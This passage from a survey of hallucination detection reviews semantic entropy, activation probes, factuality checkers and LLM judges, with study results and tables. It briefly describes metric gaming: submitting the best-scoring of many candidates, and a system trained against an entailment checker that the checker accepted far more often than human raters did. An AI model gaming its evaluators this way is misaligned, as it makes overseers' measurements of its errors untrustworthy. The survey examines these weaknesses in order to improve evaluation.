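Long texts require extra steps because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, 45 of them false, and write six questions for each claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. For each question, they computed the entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averaged the entropy over the six questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it took 18 extra answers per claim.

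*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method differently, using an NLI model to label each of 25 samples as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neither, and taking the entropy of those labels as the score. If all 25 samples contradict the claim, the entropy is 0 and the claim looks safe. Including the original claim in the entropy calculation avoids this problem, since three new answers that agree with each other but not with the claim still give an entropy of 0.56.

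### Errors that the model repeats

If all ten samples give the same wrong year for the Ebola approval, 2021, they form one group with a share of 1. The semantic entropy is then 0, because ln 1 is 0. Ten samples that all give the correct year also score 0, so no entropy cutoff can reject the false answer and accept the true one.

The formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it does not measure whether a particular answer is true. A high value means the model is unsure, in the sense that it gives answers with different meanings, and a low value means it keeps giving the same one. In the example with groups of seven, two and one, the most common answer was correct even though the samples disagreed.

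Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary from one random sample to the next. They explicitly exclude errors the model learned from its training data.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, defined as those where 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. On questions from TriviaQA and a science dataset, semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54. Results near or below 0.5 follow almost directly from the definition, since these errors have the lowest possible entropy while some correct answers vary. It is more worrying that the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as Llama and Qwen models grew from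 1 or 3 billion parameters to over 70 billion, while inconsistent errors became much rarer.

A model can be confidently wrong even about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then changed the prompt, for example by adding a child's request for help with a school project. Of the answers that became wrong, 10% to 40% were above the certainty cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Models trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's had at least 0.9.

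Training on human preferences may also make samples more alike. In one comparison in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a model kept 66% of its uncertainty about individual tokens after such training, but the variety of its complete answers collapsed. The size of the effect depended heavily on the training recipe. When all of a model's answers fall into one group, sampling more of them doesn't help detect hallucination.

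### Probes that read internal activations

While a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a vector of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these vectors to predict whether a statement is false. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) traces hallucination probes to Azaria and Mitchell, whose method, SAPLMA, distinguished true from false statements better than the model's output probabilities did.

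Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for long answers. For a token with activation vector h, the probe computes:

Probability of hallucination = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for each name, date, citation or similar item in an answer and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated. The probe therefore learns to imitate this evidence-based check without running a search in use.

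The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe also trains small additional weights inside the model.

| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with additional weights | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' advantage on long answers is large, but part of it may come from the labels. Claude labeled both the training and the test answers, so a probe that learned Claude's mistakes would score higher for repeating them. In a check with 904 errors inserted into Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

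In long factual answers, the stronger probe found 72% of the hallucinated items at a cutoff that also flagged 10% of the correct ones. If an answer contains 100 names and dates, 10 of them invented, the probe would flag about 7 of the invented ones and 9 of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. Their probes also target individual items, so they may miss a sentence that states a false connection between two real people.

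*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train a model as well as to monitor it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B and graded Gemma's attempts to correct them. Probes learned to predict these labels and grades, and their predictions served as the reward in further training. The final system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer errors on its own. The rest depended on running the probes and inserting corrections while the model wrote.

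Researchers still disagree about whether probes detect falsehood or something related to it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. Such recall can also produce wrong answers. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training data. To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. For Llama 3 8B, detectors had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that relied strongly on the name, and 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. Errors that relied strongly on the name made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects.

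Probes still do better than semantic entropy on the errors that a model repeats. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the AUROC on these errors was 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a probe on a second model that was given the same answer raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93. Different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error.

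*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors and found that four of its six datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, simply comparing the answers' words gave an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. On HaluBench, one of the two datasets without this flaw, two trained probes reached about 0.91, while methods that used no labels stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, perhaps because a model can misreport a document without being uncertain. Only about 100 answers per dataset were left for testing, so small differences mean little.

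### Cost and access

The methods differ in how much extra text the model has to generate and how much access to the model the user needs.

| Method | Extra text to generate | Access to the model | Labeled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 full answers, or 4 with a small loss | Text only | None |
| Semantic entropy, short answers | 10 answers | Text; token probabilities for the standard version | None |
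| Semantic entropy, biographies | 18 short answers per claim | Text only | None |
| Activation probe (Obeso and colleagues) | None | Activations | About 2,000 to 25,000 answers |

The sampling methods also have to compare the answers, usually with an NLI model or another language model. A trained probe needs neither the extra samples nor the comparison. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 0.11 seconds per prompt for SAPLMA, not counting the time to extract the activations.

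A compromise that uses less compute is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. Its training labels are entropies computed from samples, so nobody has to label answers as true or false. But a false answer that the model always repeats gets a label of 0, so the probe learns to predict low entropy for such answers. Obeso and colleagues describe these probes as somewhat less accurate than sampling.

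People who use a commercial model through an API usually cannot read its activations. They can instead run its answers through an open model and apply a probe there, which requires an extra pass over the text. In tests with five open models, Obeso and colleagues found that a probe's AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers.

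## Where the newer checkers fail

Researchers have tested the newer checkers in the same ways as the overlap metrics, by planting errors in good texts and by comparing the checkers' outputs with human labels. Entailment models, question-based methods, claim pipelines and LLM judges usually do better than ROUGE, but they still miss many errors, often disagree with each other, and partly depend on the same surface features.

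### One wrong word in a summary

For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers add a single error to human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries, changing as little as possible. In one summary about football clubs, "homegrown" players became "foreign" players. This gave 889 pairs of summaries that differ only in the added error. Every metric, including BLEU and ROUGE, compared the summaries with the source article.

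The table covers the 693 pairs for which the workers had to introduce a particular type of error. Consistency is the percentage of pairs in which the altered summary scored lower than the original. AUROC, shown multiplied by 100, measures how well the scores separate altered summaries from originals across all articles. BARTScore is based on the probability that a summarization model assigns to the text.

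| Metric | Consistency | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| SummaC | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2 (precision) | 67.2 | 53.2 |
| BLEU | 66.1 | 50.6 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| FactCC | 59.5 | 57.2 |

Two dedicated checkers, Q² and FactCC, were less consistent than BLEU and ROUGE. Ties count as failures, which may explain the result for Q². A question-based checker can give both versions the same score if none of its questions concerns the changed word.

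BARTScore was the most consistent metric, but its AUROC was only 60.1. Suppose the correct summaries of two articles score 0.80 and 0.60, and a planted error lowers each score by 0.02. Each correct summary still outscores its altered version, so consistency is 100%. But the false summary of the first article (0.78) outscores the true summary of the second (0.60), so the AUROC is 75. With many articles and equally small drops, the AUROC would approach 50. A developer normally has no corrected version of a summary to compare it with, so AUROC is the better guide to practical use.

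Errors made from the article's own words were harder to detect. ROUGE-2's consistency was 57.1% for these errors and 77.7% for errors that brought in outside words. The difference was much smaller for QAFactEval, at 84.7% and 88.1%.

Errors that take common sense to notice were also difficult to detect. An article about a burglary mentioned an elevator that several businesses used. When one worker changed "communal elevator shaft" to "private elevator shaft", only 4 of the 12 metrics tested gave the original a higher score. When another worker changed the elevator shaft to a staircase, 9 metrics scored the original higher. Overall, the planted errors were harder to detect than those made by real summarizers. On a comparable set of machine-written summaries, most metrics had AUROCs between 70 and 84.

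### LLM judges and planted errors

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan et al., 2024) ran a similar test on LLM judges. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts, and the researchers used language models to create 2,400 altered versions of its answers. Of these, 516 were harmless rewrites. The others each contained one of 22 kinds of fault, such as a wrong number, a missing fact or a calculation error, and people checked each fault. On average, the judges missed more than half of the faults.

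The next table covers the harmless rewrites and the 483 faults in factual answers. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the other two columns, counting a rewrite that wasn't penalized as a correct verdict.

| Judge and setup | Factual faults caught | Harmless rewrites penalized | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, score with explanation | 46% | 29% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed hallucination rubric | 24% | 3% | 60.5% |
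| GPT-4 Turbo, choice between the two versions | 48% | 7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a reference | 89% | 37% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, with a reference | 99% | 87% | 56.0% |

The reference helped GPT-4 Turbo, but the 89% figure overstates how much. Without a reference, a judge counted as catching a fault only if it scored the altered answer lower than the original. With one, any score below full marks counted, so a judge that never gave full marks would have been credited with catching every fault. Llama almost never gave full marks. The reference was also the unaltered answer, so the judge only had to spot a difference between two nearly identical texts. An independently written reference would make the task harder.

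The detailed rubric may have lowered the catch rate because it used a three-point scale, on which one wrong date may not change the score. A five-point scale helped slightly. Sometimes the judge described the error in its explanation but still left the score unchanged.

These judges date from 2024, and their miss rates don't apply to current models. When given a clear rule and a reference, the best of the newer judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested agreed with human annotators almost as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

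### Answers that get steadily worse

A checker may detect that an answer is wrong without measuring how wrong it is. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google. They had a language model paraphrase each reference answer, then alter more details at each of four further levels. In one answer, the date of the US declaration of independence changed from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776 at the first level and to August 5, 1781 at the second, and by the fourth level the answer described the colonies as breaking away from Spanish rule.

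The table shows Kendall's correlation between the level of corruption and the score. A value of −1 means that the score fell each time the level of corruption rose.

| Method | Model | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 |
| Claims, checked by a language model (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 |
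| Claims, checked by an NLI model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 |
| Claims, checked by an NLI model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 |

The claim pipelines split both the answer and the reference into claims and compute precision, recall and F1. They tracked the corruption better than any judge did. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3 70B, which did better when it only extracted claims for an NLI model than when it graded whole answers.

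This ranking may not carry over to frontier judges. The experiments, from a 2025 workshop paper, used open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters as judges. Gharsallah and colleagues note that they did not thoroughly evaluate models that reason before answering.

The scoring scale also put the judges at a disadvantage, because they had to give whole numbers from 1 to 5, while F1 can take many values. If a judge scores the five versions 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2, it has put none in the wrong order, but Kendall's correlation is only −0.80 or −0.89, depending on how the formula treats ties. Ties alone could therefore account for much of the gap, and a finer scale would be easy to try.

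The test also suits methods that count claims, because each level of corruption alters more details. A judge may reasonably give more weight to the main point. For example, the most corrupted answer to the question of who breaks a tie in the US Senate still names the vice president, although it gets the legal citation and several numbers wrong. Almost everything in the corrupted answers also has a counterpart in the reference. Real answers often add true details that the reference lacks, which would lower a claim pipeline's precision.

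### Scores that rise with filler

Some checkers that compare a text with its source may rely on cues unrelated to truth. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found signs that metrics for summaries and dialogue depended on word overlap, text length and predictability. These metrics often misranked the best summarization systems of the time.

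Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six newer checkers. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confident and right about it, and hard if the classifier was confident and wrong. All six checkers did worse on the hard summaries. This could happen if the checkers used the same features as the classifier, but also if the hard summaries contained subtler errors or more labeling mistakes.

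Their experiments with edited summaries are more direct evidence. They compared the effects of correcting an error and of making edits that should not matter. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. For most of the other checkers, leaving the error in place and adding a random sentence from the source raised the score about as much as correcting it, or more.

Averaging over sentences can produce this effect, since each added sentence that the source supports dilutes the low score of the false one.

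Even text with no content can raise a score. Ramprasad and Wallace appended phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. The scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck (a small model trained to check claims against documents) typically rose by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as after a real correction. In an example picked to show the effect, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when they added a sentence saying that the summary was consistent with the document.

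The sixth checker, GPT-4o-mini prompted as a judge, was hardly affected by filler and consistently scored corrected summaries higher. However, it relied partly on its own knowledge. In one test, the source was a Wikipedia article altered to contain a false fact. The judge should have scored the false statement that matched this source higher, but in 3.1% of cases it gave the higher score to the true statement that contradicted it. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported statement higher only 0.2% of the time. The effect is small here, but it could matter for fiction or for facts that have changed since the judge's training.

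### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on 14 sets of claims paired with documents, drawn from 11 datasets. Two of the checkers had nearly the same average balanced accuracy: 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model. Yet they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 sets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A developer who used only one of them to study a system's errors would miss some errors.

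Equal balanced accuracy can also hide opposite tendencies. On questions written by experts, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. This affects the hallucination rate that each would report. If e is the true share of unsupported claims, a is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and u the share of unsupported claims that it catches, then:

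Reported rate = e × u + (1 − e) × (1 − a)

If 10% of a system's claims are unsupported, a checker that accepts 68% of supported claims (a = 0.68) and flags 53% of unsupported ones (u = 0.53) will report a rate of 34%. With the two values swapped, it will report 49%. Both checkers have a balanced accuracy of 60.5%, and both greatly overstate the rate because most of the claims they flag are supported.

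The errors are larger when one unsupported claim is enough to fail a whole response. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points for a single system, but it underestimated the share of summaries with at least one such claim by up to 29.8 points.

Checkers can also mislead a developer who compares systems. On the eight sets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo got an average of 26% of the pairwise comparisons wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%. A comparison counted as wrong if the checker found a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed a difference that the labels showed. No checker rated the significantly worse of two systems as significantly better.

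Godbole and Jia also found that the checkers depended on word overlap. They sorted claims by ROUGE-2 precision against the source document. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. The checkers also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when those claims shared few word pairs with the source. Like ROUGE, these checkers can therefore miss an invented detail in an otherwise copied sentence.

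A small set of human labels can reduce the error in the rates a checker reports. Godbole and Jia adjusted Bespoke-MiniCheck's cutoff until its reported rate matched the rate from human labels for one system, then applied that cutoff to five others. On answers to search questions, the average error in the reported rate fell from 14.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Choosing the cutoff with the best balanced accuracy instead raised the error to 20.2 points.

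Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found similar disagreement in dialogue and question answering. They applied six kinds of metric to answers from 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models appeared to hallucinate less according to some metrics and more according to others. This was partly because Gemma models often declined to answer, and these refusals received low scores from a metric based on similarity to the source but high scores from a GPT-4 judge.

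Only other datasets had human labels, so the results for the 37 models show that the metrics disagreed but not which was right. On the labeled data, the GPT-4 judge was the only single metric that did well throughout, with F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.84, where guessing would give 0.50 to 0.56. An entailment model trained on dialogue scored 0.74 to 0.83 on one dialogue benchmark but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of another. A checker's results on one dataset therefore don't reliably predict its results on another.

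### Word overlap on hotel descriptions

In one practical test, counting words did better than most of the newer methods. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied hotel highlights, one-sentence advertisements that a language model writes from a hotel's description. For each of 120 highlights, about 20 people judged whether it contained an error. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and the share of people who found an error in the highlight.

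| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings (LaBSE) | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

The overlap was measured against the source description. The task had no human-written references because the aim was to produce about ten different highlights for each hotel. The result therefore doesn't support using ROUGE against a reference to detect hallucination. It fits the pattern in *TRUE*, where counting shared words worked well if unsupported replies had little to do with the source. A highlight about views across the Hudson River shares few words with the description of a hotel in Dubai, but a wrong distance to the airport would be much harder to detect this way.

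The difference between 0.63 and 0.67 is too small to mean much with 120 examples. The choice of entailment model mattered far more. The older model gave almost every highlight a probability near 0 or 1, which left little basis for ranking them.

The study also reports that LLM judges were unreliable, with GPT-4o marking far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. But this result came from a separate test on 496 highlights, in which annotators had to mark the exact words that were wrong, so it doesn't show that word overlap beats an LLM judge. The human labels were also poor. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample found that slightly more than half of the marked passages contained no error. For the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with one set of human annotations more closely than a second set of human annotations did (an F1 of 0.15 against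 0.11).

### Faithful summaries that say too little

A system could pass even a perfect faithfulness checker by copying one sentence from the source or by stating almost nothing, because the checker measures only whether the source supports what the summary states. The table uses the Ebola article again, with its reference, "The FDA approved the first vaccine against Ebola in 2019."

| Candidate | Supported by the article | ROUGE-1 F1 |
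|---|---|---|
| The first Ebola vaccine won FDA approval in 2019. | Yes | 0.74 |
| There was an Ebola outbreak in 2014. | Yes | 0.24 |
| The FDA approved the first vaccine against Ebola in 2021. | No | 0.90 |

The second candidate passes a faithfulness check even though it leaves out the news. The third has the wrong year but gets the highest ROUGE score. Only the first does well on both measures. For this reason, Maynez and colleagues advised pairing entailment with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE.

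The pairing still has ROUGE's faults. A summary can score low because it uses different words or selects different facts from the reference, so a fall in ROUGE doesn't prove that a system has become less informative. When Roit and colleagues trained a system for faithfulness, ROUGE-1 fell, yet raters found that more of its summaries covered the important points.

### Arguments for keeping references

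References are worth keeping for coverage and also because they make a metric harder to game. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that using a reference-free metric amounts to using one text-generating model to evaluate another. Because the metric needs no hidden information, a developer can generate many candidates for each test item, score them all and submit the one with the highest score. The metric may also favor systems similar to its own model and penalize better texts, including those written by people. Deutsch, Dror and Roth therefore recommend using such metrics to diagnose a system's behavior but not to measure progress on a task.

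The system that Roit and colleagues trained illustrates the risk of optimizing against a checker. The entailment model that provided its reward accepted far more of its summaries than human raters did. A hidden reference prevents developers from optimizing directly on the test items, but a system can still raise its expected ROUGE score on XSum by guessing details that journalists tend to include.

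On the other side, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) points out that references are expensive, and hard to create at all for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation. The hotel highlights have a similar problem, because no single reference could represent ten different good answers.

A checker can also measure coverage without relying on matching words, by splitting the reference into claims and counting how many the candidate contains, as the recall part of the RAGAS metric does. For the Ebola article, the claims might be that the FDA approved a vaccine, that it was the first against Ebola, and that this happened in 2019. The sentence about the outbreak contains none of these, while "The first Ebola vaccine won FDA approval" contains two.

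Maynez and colleagues describe earlier work in which people wrote questions from a reference summary, then tested whether readers could answer them from the system's summary. They also mention the pyramid method, in which experts mark the important information a summary should contain.

These methods no longer depend on wording, but someone still has to decide which facts matter. A reference records one person's choice, and a list of required claims can combine the choices of several people. QuestEval avoids this work by generating questions from the source. But a good short summary omits many of a long article's details, so the program needs a way to identify which omissions are serious.
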